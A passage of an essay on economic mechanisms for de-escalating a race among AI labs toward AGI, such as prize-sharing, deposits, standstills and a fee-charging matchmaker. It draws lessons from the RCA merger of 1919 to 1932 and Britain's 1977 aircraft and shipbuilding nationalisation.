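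Tan proposes to raise S with a windfall clause, an idea from O'Keefe and colleagues in 2020, under which a developer promises in advance to share exceptional profits from AI. The promise falls due only after someone has won, and Tan assumes that the winner would by then dominate everyone else, so it is hard to see who would enforce it. Shares in a merged entity would give each lab its claim before anyone wins, so the lab would not have to rely on the winner's goodwill. Rivals have divided a merged company's shares before, as with RCA between 1919 and 1932.

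Inside a complete merger, equity works differently from S. A lab that owns 22% of the merged entity receives 22% of the profits, whichever team builds the winning model. Building it first earns the lab nothing extra, so any fixed share, even a small one, removes its team's motive to race the others.

The size of the share matters again when a lab can break away. Suppose two labs own 40% and 60% of a merged entity, with the same numbers as before and V = 300. If the smaller lab stays while the entity deploys, it expects 0.4 × 240 − 200 = −104. If it leaves and deploys first, it expects −60, so it leaves. If the merger agreement required a departing lab to give its former partner 40% of its winnings, the smaller lab would expect −156 from leaving, so it would stay. A share in the entity is therefore equivalent to Tan's S only if the entity also has an enforceable claim on whatever a departing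 member builds. That requires custody of the weights and some legal control over models that members develop elsewhere.

Gan's results support the idea that competition for the prize causes most of the danger. In Gan's baseline, the probability of catastrophe is 75% if three labs race and about 4% if they follow a common rule. Removing the contest for the prize closes more than 90% of that gap, even if each lab still counts only its own part of the hazard. The share falls to 69% when Gan assumes that racing carries a 25% risk. These shares also depend on the order in which Gan removes the two causes. Averaging over both orders gives 65% in the baseline and 44% in the 25% case. Even 44% would make sharing the prize quite valuable, though all these figures depend on Gan's assumed racing speed.

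### Deposits, rescuers and the option of waiting

Tan also considers making the leader post a deposit that it forfeits if it deploys without an independent safety certificate. Tan calculates that the deposit must be 2D, or 2,000 in the example, for the players to choose what the planner would. Tan concedes that no company or state could post twice the cost of a global catastrophe.

The required deposit is smaller if the trigger works as Tan describes it. In Tan's text, the leader loses the deposit for any uncertified deployment, whether or not harm follows, but the formula charges it only when deployment goes wrong, which has a 20% chance here. If the loss is certain, a deposit of 400 deters as much as one of 2,000 does under the formula. Deposits and shares can also replace each other. A certain forfeit of 100 lowers the share needed from 0.4 to 0.3. A sponsor faces the same trade-off between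 penalties and payments when it tries to deter secret training.

Shares do much less to discourage racing if each lab thinks it is the safest. Suppose a lab puts its own chance of safe deployment at 0.8 and its rival's at 0.7. By its own estimate, leading lowers the risk of catastrophe by 10 percentage points, which is worth 100 when D = 1,000. That covers the whole cost of going first, so the lab would want to lead at any positive value of V. Raising S to 0.4 or 0.5 doesn't change this. Tan calls the extra motive the "saviour premium" and points to the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, who have all justified racing by the need to stay ahead of less careful or less trustworthy rivals.

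A lab with this belief will not join for a bigger stake. It might join if it trusted the merged entity to be at least as careful as itself, so the merger terms need to cover safety procedures and who controls them. Two labs that both hold this belief can each sincerely refuse to merge on the other's terms.

For anyone designing a merger, the weakest point in Tan's argument is that each player assumes its rival will deploy if it doesn't. The argument therefore compares leading with following but never considers both players waiting. At V = 300, joint waiting would give each player 0, which is better than −60. Either would keep to a standstill if it were confident that the other would, because breaking it brings a loss. Tan contrasts the paper with work by Abraham, Kavner and Moon for the RAND Corporation (2025), who found that restraint can be stable before a race begins if the harm from misaligned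 AGI exceeds the advantage of being first. The labs are already racing, but a binding standstill might return them to something like that earlier position.

In the example, a trusted standstill would hold without any shares until V reached 375. Between 375 and 625, deploying is profitable for the leader but harmful overall, so shares or penalties are needed to deter it. Inspection helps labs trust the standstill, but Tan warns that it can backfire late in the race. A lab that learns its rival is about to finish may deploy an unsafe system in a last attempt to avoid losing, so Tan wants inspection to be combined with prize-sharing.

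The players in Tan's model are two states, and the winner dominates the other militarily and economically. Rival American labs overtake one another within weeks and sell to overlapping customers, so a private lab that comes second probably keeps much more than nothing. If so, S is above zero before any merger and the sponsor has a smaller gap to fill. Tan's model also treats deployment as a single event, but real labs release a new model every few months and can withdraw one that causes trouble. Both differences suggest that a share of 40% is too high for today's commercial race. They matter less if one lab is close to AI that can improve itself, because a short lead could then become permanent.

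### Charging the labs that stay out

In the five-firm example a lab gains when others merge without it. Jehiel, Moldovanu and Stacchetti (1996), in *How (Not) to Sell Nuclear Weapons*, study the opposite case, in which a buyer's purchase hurts everyone else. They begin with Ukraine, which inherited 176 intercontinental missiles when the Soviet Union broke up. Neither the United States nor Russia wanted the missiles, but both feared that others would get them, and both paid. In 1994 the United States gave Ukraine $350 million in economic aid, another $350 million for dismantling the weapons, and a further $200 million. Russia reportedly cancelled about $900 million in debts.

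Jehiel and colleagues then work out how a seller can collect the most money. The seller announces the rules in advance. If every buyer takes part and a sale would do more harm than good, the seller keeps the item and charges each buyer the loss it would suffer if the rival it fears most got the item. If one buyer refuses to take part, the seller gives the item to the rival that buyer fears most.

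Suppose a sponsor controls a block of chips that is worth 50 to any of three labs, and would cost each of the other two 40 if one lab got it. The sponsor offers to keep the chips if each lab pays slightly less than 40, and threatens to give them to a competitor of any lab that refuses. Each lab pays to avoid losing 40, so the sponsor collects almost 120 without selling anything. Selling the chips would bring in at most 90, because the two labs that didn't get them would be harmed anyway and so would pay nothing. The labs would all be better off if they all refused, but an agreement to refuse would be unstable, because any one lab could break it and buy the chips for slightly less than they are worth to it.

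The sponsor therefore partly controls a lab's outside option. It can announce that if a lab refuses to join, the merger will go ahead with the lab's rivals and give them first claim on new chips. Like a threatened penalty, this lowers the minimum share the lab will accept, because it would face a stronger competitor as an outsider.

Such a threat has to be severe to make joining more profitable than holding out. In the five-firm example, if a sponsor froze the outsider's output at its old level of 1/6, the outsider would still earn about 0.07, more than the 0.05 it would get as an equal partner, because the merged firm raises the price. The sponsor would have to cut the outsider's output by about a third to make joining the better choice. A standstill at current scale may therefore not be enough to make outsiders join, although it would stop them from growing at the merged entity's expense.

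Jehiel and colleagues acknowledge that when a transaction benefits bystanders, each has a reason to stay out and benefit for free. The seller can then threaten a non-participant only with the least good of several good outcomes. A merged entity that slows down and publishes its safety research would benefit outsiders in this way, so the sponsor's threat has to come from chips, contracts or law, not from the merger alone.

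The threat also has to be believable. Jehiel and colleagues assume that the seller can commit to rules it may later not want to carry out. A sponsor that merges labs to make AI safer would defeat its own purpose by giving chips to the most reckless lab to punish a careful one, and both labs know it. A promise to favour the merged entity is easier to believe, because the sponsor wants to do that anyway. Labs have also learned from the threats and court cases of 2026 that a government can lose part of its leverage after making a threat.

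The scheme resists collusion only if buyers cannot pay one another, an assumption that fails for labs. Jehiel and colleagues show that when buyers can pay one another, some side deal would make them better off than almost any outcome the seller can bring about. The seller can, however, design rules that tempt some buyers out of a side deal it foresees. Labs have lobbyists, shared investors and a joint standards body in preparation, so they could coordinate a refusal more easily than the buyers in the model. Antitrust law would stop some of this coordination, but not joint lobbying.

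The simple scheme's other assumption is that the seller knows how much each sale would hurt each buyer. When Jehiel and colleagues let buyers keep this information private, the seller cannot set payments that make a buyer reveal how much harm its purchase would do to others, because that harm doesn't affect what the buyer is willing to pay. The seller has to use the average harm instead, and sometimes sells when it should not. In a merger, each lab knows best how dangerous its unreleased models would be in a race. The sponsor can't rely on the price of joining to reveal this, so it has to inspect.

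### A matchmaker without a sponsor

All of these schemes need someone with power over the labs. No world government exists to enforce Tan's remedies, so Kapelko (2026) proposes a voluntary alternative in *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race*. An independent body finds pairs of labs that would gain by sharing chips, data or discoveries that don't compete. It charges them a fee on each deal and spends the money on alignment research, which aims to make AI systems do what their developers intend. This makes deployment safer sooner, so x shrinks and the suicide region eventually closes.

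Labs will use a matchmaker only if its fee is lower than both the total gain from the deal and the cost of arranging the same deal directly, which includes finding assets that fit together, agreeing on intellectual property and checking that the other side delivers. Suppose two labs are worth 1,000 each and cooperation would add 5%, a gain of 100 that they split equally. If arranging the deal alone would cost them 120, they won't do it without help, but they will use the matchmaker for any fee under 100.

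Kapelko sets the fee by a rule rather than leaving it to the matchmaker. Because cooperation also speeds up the race, the fee must equal the expected damage from the lost time. Suppose the deal brings deployment forward by 0.2 years, and a year less of safety research would lower the chance of a safe outcome by 16 percentage points. The deal then raises the chance of catastrophe by 3.2 points, and if a catastrophe does damage D = 1,000, the fee is 32. Both labs still gain. But if D were 5,000, the fee would be 160 and the labs would refuse the deal. Kapelko expects the gains from cooperation to far exceed any reasonable fee, but the mechanism doesn't guarantee this. The deals that labs refuse because of the fee would do more harm than good, so losing them is not a problem in itself, but the fund then receives nothing in the most dangerous cases.

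Once the matchmaker has introduced two labs, they might deal directly and avoid its fee. Kapelko proposes excluding labs that do this from all later deals. In the example, each lab would save its half of the fee, 16, by cheating once, and would give up 34 on every future deal. Whether this deters a lab depends on how likely future deals are. If it puts a 90% chance on each further round, the lost deals are worth about 306 and it stays. If the chance is below about one third, it gains more by cheating. Kapelko argues that a small group of labs will keep meeting one another and so will value the future highly. That is doubtful for labs that expect the race to be over in a year or two, and more doubtful as the end gets closer.

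Kapelko also splits the gain from each deal equally and ignores how the deal affects the labs' positions in the race. If a lab worth 1,000 pairs with one worth 100, the same 5% gain in their combined value adds 27.5 to each, so the leader grows by less than 3% and the laggard by more than a quarter. In Tan's model everything depends on who gets there first, so a leader has good reason to decline. The matchmaker would mostly attract pairs of similar labs, or laggards who want to catch up together.

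The most serious weakness Kapelko identifies is a leak into capabilities, where research that a lab counts as safety work also makes its models more capable. If the share of funded work that leaks is above a critical level, the matchmaker cannot win, however many deals it arranges. In a more exact version of the calculation, any leak at all means that beyond some point extra deals speed up the race more than they make it safer. Kapelko would fund only projects whose results correlate weakly with general capability benchmarks, but accepts that current methods cannot remove all of the overlap.

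The matchmaker also has to start well before the labs reach the point where deploying is worthwhile, and even in Kapelko's favourable case, doubling the flow of deals shortens the wait by a factor of only about 1.4. The fee is hard to set because it depends on D and on how quickly research makes AI safer, and there is no accepted estimate of either.

Prize-sharing matters here too, because Kapelko's proof that the suicide region closes in a finite time requires S to be above zero. With I = 100 and D = 1,000, a follower's share of 40% closes the region once deployment is 80% safe, which agrees with Tan's formula. With a share of 10%, safety has to reach 98.75%, and with 1%, 99.9%. A voluntary scheme that leaves the winner nearly everything would therefore depend almost entirely on safety research to close the region.

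Governments can also undo the scheme. Kapelko concedes that a state could finance its labs or shield them from liability in return for ignoring the matchmaker, and that national programmes could run ahead on their own. The matchmaker may also need a government's help from the start. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) reports that people inside the labs worry that working with competitors would draw antitrust scrutiny, and calls on governments to create specific ways for labs to cooperate. A private matchmaker can find partners and draft contracts, but it cannot exempt its members from competition law.

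## RCA, 1919 to 1932: merging rivals by giving them shares

In 1919 the US Navy persuaded General Electric to set up the Radio Corporation of America (RCA). RCA took over the American arm of Britain's Marconi company, and within two years General Electric's main rivals in radio were among RCA's shareholders. Only American Marconi merged completely. The others kept their own factories, laboratories and staff and shared only their radio patents, so RCA is closer to a scheme in which AI labs pool their best models than to a full merger.

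### The Navy stops a sale

General Electric owned the Alexanderson alternator, the best machine of its day for sending radio messages across an ocean. After the First World War, British Marconi offered about $3 million for 24 complete transmitters, and later another $1 million towards development costs. *History of Communications-Electronics in the United States Navy* (Howeth, 1963) recounts that naval officers heard of the negotiations and feared that Britain, which already dominated undersea cables, would dominate radio too. In April 1919 Admiral Bullard and Commander Hooper asked General Electric's directors to end the talks. The directors objected that they had spent over $1 million on the alternator and that no American company could buy it, but they agreed after some appeals to their patriotism.

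The officers then suggested that General Electric form a company to use the alternator itself. Owen Young, who negotiated for General Electric, thought such a company would fail without a government charter giving it a monopoly. The Navy helped draft a charter that committed the Navy to urging Congress to grant the monopoly. But when the Secretary of the Navy, Josephus Daniels, returned from Europe, he would not sign without consulting others, because the plan seemed to create a monopoly and he still preferred government ownership. General Electric had given up a sale because it relied on officials who could not deliver what they had promised. It went ahead without the charter, probably because forming its own radio company was now the best way to recover what it had spent.

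American Marconi had even less choice. The government had seized its stations during the war and did not return them until March 1920. The State Department had refused to help the company expand in South America because of its British ties, and Hooper had told its general manager, Edward Nally, that the Navy disliked foreign control. The British parent sold its 364,826 shares in September 1919, partly because it believed Congress might ban foreign-controlled stations. Daniels also promised General Electric that Federal Telegraph, a Californian competitor, could not build commercial transmitters until he had made a final decision. The Navy spent almost nothing on the merger because it had made refusing so unattractive.

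### Patents that blocked one another

Control of American Marconi did not give RCA a working radio system. The clearest obstacle was that rights to the vacuum tube, the component that detects and amplifies radio signals, were divided and disputed. *Economics of the Radio Industry* (Jome, 1926) describes these disputes. American Marconi held the Fleming patent on a two-element tube. Lee de Forest had greatly improved the tube by adding a third element, but a court ruled that he had infringed Fleming's patent. He had sold most of his rights to the telephone company AT&T. General Electric was also fighting Western Electric, AT&T's manufacturing subsidiary, over who had invented the method of creating a proper vacuum inside the tube.

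As a result, nobody could lawfully make the best tube for general sale. During the war the government had let manufacturers use one another's inventions and accepted the liability, but that protection ended when the war did. Young later told the Senate that there had been "a complete stalemate", because no company held enough patents to build a system.

Any of these firms could hold out, but unlike in the five-firm example, doing so would hurt it. A radio company that stayed outside still could not make the tube, and its rivals could not make it without that company's patents. This made a bargain easier to reach than it would be among AI labs, which can train models without each other's permission.

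### The terms

General Electric signed an agreement with RCA on 20 November 1919. Each could use the other's radio patents, and RCA became the only American seller of General Electric's radio equipment and agreed not to manufacture. General Electric received 2 million common shares and 135,174 preferred shares, which carried a 7% dividend. American Marconi's owners also received 2 million common shares, in return for patents, goodwill and the business itself. For its physical assets they were to get up to 2 million preferred shares with a face value of $5 each, fewer if an appraiser valued the assets at less than $9.5 million. The common shares had no stated value, so the two sides did not have to agree on what the patents were worth.

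AT&T joined on 1 July 1920, after the Navy wrote to ask it and General Electric to settle the tube dispute. It exchanged patent licences and paid $2.5 million for half a million preferred shares and half a million common shares. The preferred shares had a face value of $2.5 million, so the common shares were in effect free. United Fruit, which ran radio stations for its banana ships and plantations, joined early in 1921, and Westinghouse joined that summer.

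Preferred and common shares carried equal votes. The share counts for the spring of 1921 in Archer (1939), in *Big Business and Radio*, which include the shares about to go to Westinghouse, therefore give the following division of power:

| Partner | Main contribution | Share of votes | Business it kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| General Electric | Alternator and tube patents | 30.8% | 60% of the manufacturing for RCA |
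| Westinghouse | Patents on radio reception | 20.6% | 40% of the manufacturing for RCA |
| AT&T | De Forest's tube patents, $2.5 million | 10.3% | Wire telephones, and public telephone service by radio |
| United Fruit | Patents of its radio subsidiary | 4.1% | Its own Caribbean radio network |
| Others, mainly former American Marconi shareholders | Stations, staff, Fleming patent | 34.1% | None, since RCA took over the business |

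By December 1921 the board had 14 members. General Electric and the former American Marconi each had four, and no partner came near a majority. The licences, most of which ran until 1945, covered the partners' future inventions as well as their existing ones. Otherwise a partner could have joined, learned what the others knew and kept its next discovery to itself.

Three rules protected the government's aims. Only American citizens could be directors or officers, foreigners could vote no more than 20% of the shares, and the directors could invite the government to take part in the company's affairs. The directors asked President Wilson to nominate a senior naval officer to present the government's views at their meetings. He approved Bullard, who attended 29 of the 32 meetings. A citizenship rule would hurt an AI merger more, since it would bar Demis Hassabis, who is British, from any senior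 post.

The partners also protected themselves against a government takeover, a sensible precaution while Daniels was campaigning for public ownership. If the government took over RCA in peacetime, American Marconi's former property would go back to that company and, under most of the agreements, the patent rights would go back to the firms that had granted them. A lab's owners might ask for something similar, but a sponsor could hardly agree, because returning the assets would put dangerous models back under the control of several competing firms.

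American Marconi's staff moved to RCA together, as Hooper had suggested to Young. Howeth quotes a description saying that the only change they noticed was "a different company name on the pay check". Nally became RCA's president, and David Sarnoff, who had started at American Marconi as an office boy, was soon its general manager. Keeping the staff made the merger quick, but they also kept their old habits. RCA refused to sell tubes to rival operators, or to shipowners who did not buy its equipment or use its maintenance service. In December 1920 Hooper complained to Young that a few people in RCA were determined to monopolise radio apparatus. Howeth, himself a naval officer, blames the Marconi men. RCA began selling to those customers in 1922, with restrictions. Howeth mentions no decision that Bullard's presence on the board changed.

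### The late arrival

Westinghouse, General Electric's major rival, held out longest of the partners. In the spring of 1920 it bought into the International Radio Telegraph Company, which owned a valuable method of receiving signals, and planned its own transatlantic service. International's president sailed to Europe to find operators to exchange messages with, but learned that Young had already secured them for RCA.

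Westinghouse responded by buying patents to make itself harder to leave out. In the autumn it paid $335,000 for patents belonging to Edwin Armstrong and Michael Pupin, including Armstrong's feedback circuit, an important improvement in receivers. Westinghouse joined RCA on 30 June 1921, and its side received a million shares of each type, twice AT&T's holding, along with 40% of the manufacturing.

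That was a good price, although well below the 44% that the last of five firms could demand in the earlier calculation. Westinghouse could block the others but had almost no independent long-distance radio business to fall back on, so both sides lost by waiting. Westinghouse also brought a whole company with it, so the patents explain only part of the price. Still, a sponsor that pays latecomers according to the trouble they can cause gives them a reason to become more disruptive before they join. An AI lab would do this by training a more dangerous model or hiring a rival's key team, which is another argument for setting the valuation date in the past.

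British Marconi also bargained hard when it joined RCA in a South American venture. It accepted two board seats out of seven, then pressed for as many as RCA had, and by the end of 1920 had four out of nine. French and German companies also had concessions there, and in 1921 the four companies agreed on equal shares and two trustees each. RCA chose an independent American as the ninth trustee and chairman, and he could veto any majority decision he thought substantially unjust to a minority. A smaller lab worried about being outvoted in a merged entity might value such a veto more than a few extra shares.

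### What the shares could not do

The partners had divided the industry before they knew what it would sell. Westinghouse's station KDKA began broadcasting from Pittsburgh in November 1920, four months after AT&T signed, and by 1922 the public wanted complete radio sets. Sarnoff had urged RCA to make a "Radio Music Box" in January 1920, but RCA was still unprepared when the boom came, partly because General Electric lacked patents it needed until Westinghouse, which held them, joined. Archer, who admired Sarnoff and had his help, also blames a cautious board.

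The boom set AT&T against its partners. Broadcasters borrowed telephone lines to carry speeches and church services to their transmitters, and AT&T regarded this as an intrusion into its field. In December 1921 Walter Gifford, an AT&T vice-president, warned Guy Tripp, Westinghouse's chairman, that Westinghouse's licence did not allow such connections. Both men sat on RCA's board. The partners also quarrelled over who could make transmitters. General Electric and Westinghouse passed transmitter orders to AT&T for over two years, until their lawyers reread the contract and decided that the two companies might have had the right to fill the orders themselves.

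AT&T's shares were too few to restrain it. With 10.3% of RCA, it lost about 10 cents on its shares for every dollar of profit it took from RCA. Even General Electric would have lost only 31 cents. AT&T sold its holding in 1922. RCA's *Annual Report of the Directors* (1923) quotes AT&T's explanation that owning the stock had not "proved to be necessary for cooperation". The licences stayed in force and AT&T's two directors left the board, but the dispute continued. According to a dissertation by Weeks, the two groups still could not agree after a 1924 arbitration that Archer calls an inconclusive victory for RCA, and AT&T sold its radio properties to RCA. Those properties became the core of the National Broadcasting Company.

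General Electric and Westinghouse stayed much closer to RCA, but probably not mainly because of their shares. They made the equipment that RCA sold, at cost plus 20% or at an agreed price, and the 60–40 division of RCA's orders gave them little reason to compete for those orders. This business worked as a conditional payment, since a partner that broke away would have lost it. The drawback was that RCA had to reconcile three engineering departments before it could bring out a product.

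Outsiders took most of the market. RCA sold $11 million of the $60 million of radio equipment that Americans bought in 1922, about 18%. By 1924 its sales had risen to $50 million, but its share had fallen to 14%. So many small manufacturers infringed its patents that RCA could not sue them all. Its many lawsuits annoyed the public, and the House of Representatives asked the Federal Trade Commission to investigate. In 1927 RCA began licensing its patents to its larger competitors for a royalty. According to Time magazine, 34 makers of sets and 14 makers of tubes took licences.

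### The break-up

The Federal Trade Commission dismissed its complaint in 1928, but in 1930 the Justice Department brought an antitrust suit. Time's *Big Pool Punned* reports that General Electric and Westinghouse then held 51% of RCA between them, and that the defendants settled to avoid a long trial while insisting they had broken no law. In *United States v. Radio Corporation of America et al*, the U.S. District Court for Delaware approved the settlement on 21 November 1932 without ruling on the charges.

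The two companies had three months to hand about half their common shares in RCA to their own shareholders, and three years to dispose of the rest. In the meantime, they could not freely vote the shares they still held. Their representatives had to leave RCA's board within ten days, though Young and one other could stay for up to five months. Nobody could still enforce the exclusive parts of the licences or the clauses that kept each partner to its own line of business.

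The owners lost little on paper. *General Electric Gives Up RCA Stock* (1932) reports that General Electric's shareholders received one RCA share for every six General Electric shares they held. But the settlement removed the terms that had held the partners together, which were joint ownership and the division of business. Young had been right to want a charter, because the Navy encouraged the merger and another part of the same government broke it up 13 years later. Labs invited to merge today would want Congress to settle the antitrust question first, because an official's encouragement does not bind the next administration, or even other departments in the current one.

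Patents made that break-up fairly safe. When AT&T sold its shares, RCA kept its rights to AT&T's inventions and could take disputes to arbitrators or a court. In 1954 General Electric was still asking the Delaware court to interpret and enforce the 1932 settlement (Maris, 1954, *United States v. Radio Corporation of America*). Infringers had to build sets and sell them openly, so RCA could find the large infringers and eventually make them pay.

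RCA could leave its partners' inventions in their own laboratories and deal with the consequences when one of them left. A merged AI entity would have to secure the model weights first, because no court can recall published copies, and people can run them privately without a factory or shop.

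## British nationalisation in the 1970s: fixing the price before owners can react

Paying in shares let RCA's partners avoid putting a price on their patents. A government that buys companies outright has to settle a price, and it usually has to announce the purchase long before completing it. The owners' actions in the meantime depend on how the government will set that price.

Suppose a government announces that it will merge the leading labs in a year and pay each lab's market value on the day of transfer. One lab is worth 100 at the time of the announcement. A large training run would cost 30 and add 80 to its value, so its owners would gain 50 by going ahead. They could gain as much without a merger, but they would still own the lab and bear the loss if the new model caused an accident. Under the merger, they sell at the higher value and the public takes on that risk. An unlisted lab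 can also raise its apparent value without training anything, for instance by selling 1% of its shares to a friendly investor at twice the usual price just before the transfer.

A fixed price removes these incentives but gives owners a reason to take value out of the lab before they hand it over. Owners who will receive 100 whatever state the lab is in can first pay themselves a dividend of 20 and end up with 120. They can also sell the lab's chips cheaply to a sister company. If the price is far below what the lab is worth, they may prefer to strip the lab completely, even if they lose the payment.

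The British government faced both problems when it nationalised the aircraft and shipbuilding industries in 1977. It based the price on a period before it won power, and wrote rules for reversing what owners did afterwards.

### A price from before the election

*Lithgow and Others v. The United Kingdom* (1986), the European Court of Human Rights' judgment on complaints from seven groups of former owners, contains the full timetable. The Labour Party had promised since 1971 to nationalise shipbuilding and aircraft manufacturing, and it took office after the election of 28 February 1974. It announced the takeover of shipbuilding on 31 July and of aircraft manufacturing that autumn. In March 1975 ministers told owners how the state would pay them. Two bills ran out of parliamentary time before a third became law on 17 March 1977. The aircraft companies passed to a new public corporation, British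 Aerospace, on 29 April, and the shipbuilders to British Shipbuilders on 1 July.

The *Aircraft and Shipbuilding Industries Act 1977* based the price on what each company's shares had been worth between 1 September 1973 and 28 February 1974. That period ended on election day, more than three years before the first transfers. For a listed share, the price was the average of 26 weekly quotations, so no single day's trading mattered much. Most of the companies had no listed shares, so the Act used the value their shares would have had on the stock exchange. A representative of the former owners negotiated that figure with the minister, and a tribunal decided if they could not agree. The government's accountants usually multiplied a company's earnings by a ratio drawn from similar listed companies.

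Ministers wanted to base the price on a recent period that the prospect of nationalisation had not distorted. This approach remained accepted despite disputes over the Act. In a House of Lords debate recorded in Hansard (1986), the official report of Parliament, a peer who called the outcome unfair acknowledged that the court and others accepted such a period as "a tolerable starting point".

The Act also stopped owners from increasing their compensation by issuing themselves free shares after the valuation period. It valued new shares at the price investors had paid for them, and at nothing if the company had given them away. If the state rescued a company after 6 November 1975, and the minister declared that it could not have paid its debts without the aid, its owners received 5% of the normal amount, or what they would have recovered in a liquidation. Without that rule, owners could have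 collected a price set when the company was healthy, even though the public had since saved it from bankruptcy.

The state paid in government bonds, which earned interest from the day of transfer, and some owners waited more than three years for the last instalment. The owners of the British Aircraft Corporation (BAC), the largest aircraft maker, received £6.1 million in February 1978 and the final £55 million in August 1980. The Act let ministers attach conditions to the early instalments, though they attached none in the cases that reached the court. A sponsor merging AI labs could also pay in instalments, and cancel the later ones if an owner published weights or hid a training run.

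Setting an early valuation date still left the price open to dispute. In January 1978 the government's accountants valued BAC at £31 million to £35 million before deductions. That August the owners' representative put its value in early 1974 at £255 million. The two sides disagreed about how much of BAC's later growth an investor could have foreseen, and they settled at £95 million after deductions. An owner with strong results could use them as evidence that the growth had been predictable, so the early date did not fully remove the reward for growing afterwards. That reward would probably be larger for an AI lab, since so much of its value rests on forecasts.

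### Reversing what owners did in between

Companies could keep paying dividends while they awaited nationalisation, but the Act capped a year's ordinary dividends at the lower of the company's net income and its last ordinary dividend from before the takeover plans. If directors had authorised more before 17 March 1975, when ministers announced the terms, the state deducted the excess from the owners' compensation. The directors themselves were liable for any excess they authorised after that date. The Act treated special dividends and other payments out of capital in much the same way, and the tribunal could order the directors to make good the loss.

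If a company sold or leased a factory without approval, the transaction was void. The state could also recover "industrial or intellectual property" that a company had transferred after the takeover announcement, if the new public corporation needed it. Under the Act, this property included patents, designs and know-how.

Contracts were harder to police, because a company that is still running has to sign some that turn out badly. The new corporation could challenge a contract only if the company could have foreseen that it would cause a loss, and only if the contract was either unusual and unnecessary for the business, or outside its ordinary course and showing "an unreasonable lack of prudence". The corporation could cancel what remained of such a contract and, if the contract was recent, ask the tribunal to make the directors or the other party pay for the losses. The tribunal had to let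 a contract stand if nobody had signed it to defeat the nationalisation. The minister could approve almost any of these transactions, even afterwards, so honest companies had a way to keep trading.

On 15 March 1977, two days before the Act became law, the Vosper group moved its ship-repair business into a separate subsidiary, hoping to keep it. The state took both businesses anyway. BAC's owners had received £31.8 million in dividends for 1973 to 1976, including a special dividend of £15 million, and the state deducted £19.7 million from their compensation. They objected that the payments had been lawful. The court replied that, with minor exceptions, they had not sought the minister's approval until the negotiations over compensation.

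These rules would catch an AI lab that sold its chips cheaply or paid its investors a large dividend before a merger. They would do much less about a lab that published its weights. A company that bought a patent could return it, but its engineers could not be made to forget a technique they had learned, and the state could not recall published weights. The contract rules also would not stop racing, because they apply to deals likely to cause the company a loss, and a reckless training run may make a lab more valuable. A sponsor would need a separate freeze on training.

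### What the growing firms lost

The case involved seven businesses, most of which had grown quickly since 1974. The table compares what the state paid for each business with the owners' estimate of its value at transfer.

| Business | Pre-tax profit, 1973 | Pre-tax profit, last full year before transfer | Owners' estimate at transfer | Compensation | Share of estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
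| BAC | £13.7m | £39.9m | £275m | £95m | 35% |
| Vosper Thornycroft | £1.7m | £5.5m | £37.7m | £5.3m | 14% |
| Vickers Shipbuilding | £2.2m | £3.7m | £25m | £14.5m | 58% |
| Yarrow Shipbuilders | £3.0m | £3.1m | £16m | £6.0m | 38% |
| Kincaid | £0.4m | £1.4m | £18m | £3.8m | 21% |
| Brooke Marine | £0.4m | £0.9m | £5m | £1.8m | 36% |
| Hall Russell | £0.5m | £0.8m | £3.5m | £1.5m | 43% |

The estimates have had little independent scrutiny, because the government thought the value at transfer irrelevant and did not challenge them in detail. Several include the premium a buyer pays for control of a whole company, which the Act excluded. The Kincaid figure is an estimate of the value of its assets rather than a sale price. Part of the gap is also explained by a general rise in share prices, of about 40% between February 1974 and July 1977. Raising Vosper Thornycroft's £5.3 million by 40% gives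 £7.4 million, which is still a fifth of what its owners claimed.

Some owners received less than the cash their companies held at transfer. Vosper Thornycroft had £5.5 million in cash, and Hall Russell had £3.4 million against compensation of £1.5 million. The court answered that cash in hand means little without accounting for a company's debts and advance payments from customers. Still, without the limits on dividends, owners might have taken more money out of the companies.

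The court found no violation of the owners' property rights. A state must normally pay an amount "reasonably related" to the value of what it takes, but it can pay less than full market value when it pursues an economic reform. The court would overrule Parliament only if Parliament's judgment was "manifestly without reasonable foundation". It thought that one formula for the whole industry had to be set in advance, and that any later valuation period would have let the prospect of nationalisation distort prices. Changing the formula midway would also have been unfair to people who had traded shares on the announced terms. The owners could not have known in 1974 that a later valuation would favour them, because by that December the share index had fallen to about half its February level.

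The court also said that the public had taken on the risk of decline as well as gained from growth, but this was only partly true. Owners of a company that merely weakened did receive the old price. But the government dropped from the bill Drypool, a shipbuilder that became insolvent after February 1974, and owners of rescued companies faced the 5% rule. The state therefore kept all the growth it had not paid for and avoided some of the worst losses. The Conservative government that took office in 1979 called the terms "grossly unfair to some of the companies", but kept them because many people had sold shares relying on them.

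The judgment shows that an early valuation date can be lawful under European human rights law, even when some owners receive only a fraction of current value. In the United States, owners would rely on a constitutional right to compensation, which may be stricter.

### Investment while owners wait

An early valuation date removes the owners' reward for any improvement, including those made by racing. An owner who will receive a 1974 price gains nothing from a better shipyard in 1977, and a lab's owners would likewise gain nothing from better security or more careful testing. They also lose nothing if the lab spends its own money on these things, as long as the dividend cap stops them from taking that money out. Managers who care about safety can therefore keep paying for it from income, although the owners have no reason to push them.

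Brooke Marine, a small builder of naval vessels, had kept its profits to invest in the business. In December 1974 its chairman asked the Department of Industry to approve some development work so that the nationalisation compensation would reflect it, but the department refused to promise that it would. The company also asked for permission to pay dividends, and it paid out £190,000 of the £1.4 million it earned after tax over three years. Its former owners said they would have asked for more if they had not expected a refusal.

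Most of the firms in the table nevertheless kept growing, so the frozen price did not stop investment. This is only weak evidence that owners will maintain a business when they won't be paid for doing so, because firms that had declined had no reason to complain to the court, and for three years nobody could be sure that the nationalisation would happen.

When Parliament nationalised coal after the Second World War, MPs debated "interim income" for colliery owners, to cover the time between the transfer of their mines and the payment of compensation (Hansard, 1946). Some owners waited for years, and the *Coal Industry (No. 2) Act 1949* provided further payments until the state had paid them in full. The interest on the 1977 bonds served the same purpose. But interim income began only at the transfer, so owners needed a separate right to a refund for investments they made beforehand.

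The 1977 Act came closest to such a refund in its rule on new shares. If owners put new money into a company by buying shares, the total compensation rose by the same amount. This would matter a great deal to AI labs, which depend on investors to cover their losses. Suppose a lab valued at 100 needs another 20 to keep operating until the transfer. Without a refund, nobody would supply it, because the money would be lost. Under the British rule, the compensation would rise to 120. New investors would need a separate class of shares, because the Act averaged the value of new and old shares of the same class, which could leave them with less than they had paid.

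The rule would also refund the cost of a race, because in 1977 it didn't matter what a company did with the new money. A lab could spend the 20 on a training run and its investors would still get it back. A sponsor would have to refund only approved spending, such as security, testing and keeping existing services running. If the lab spent 8 of the 20 on an unapproved run, the compensation would be 112. The sponsor would then have to decide which research counts as safety work, as Kapelko's matchmaker would. Repayment at cost keeps safety work going but gives investors no reason to expand it, since it leaves them no better off.

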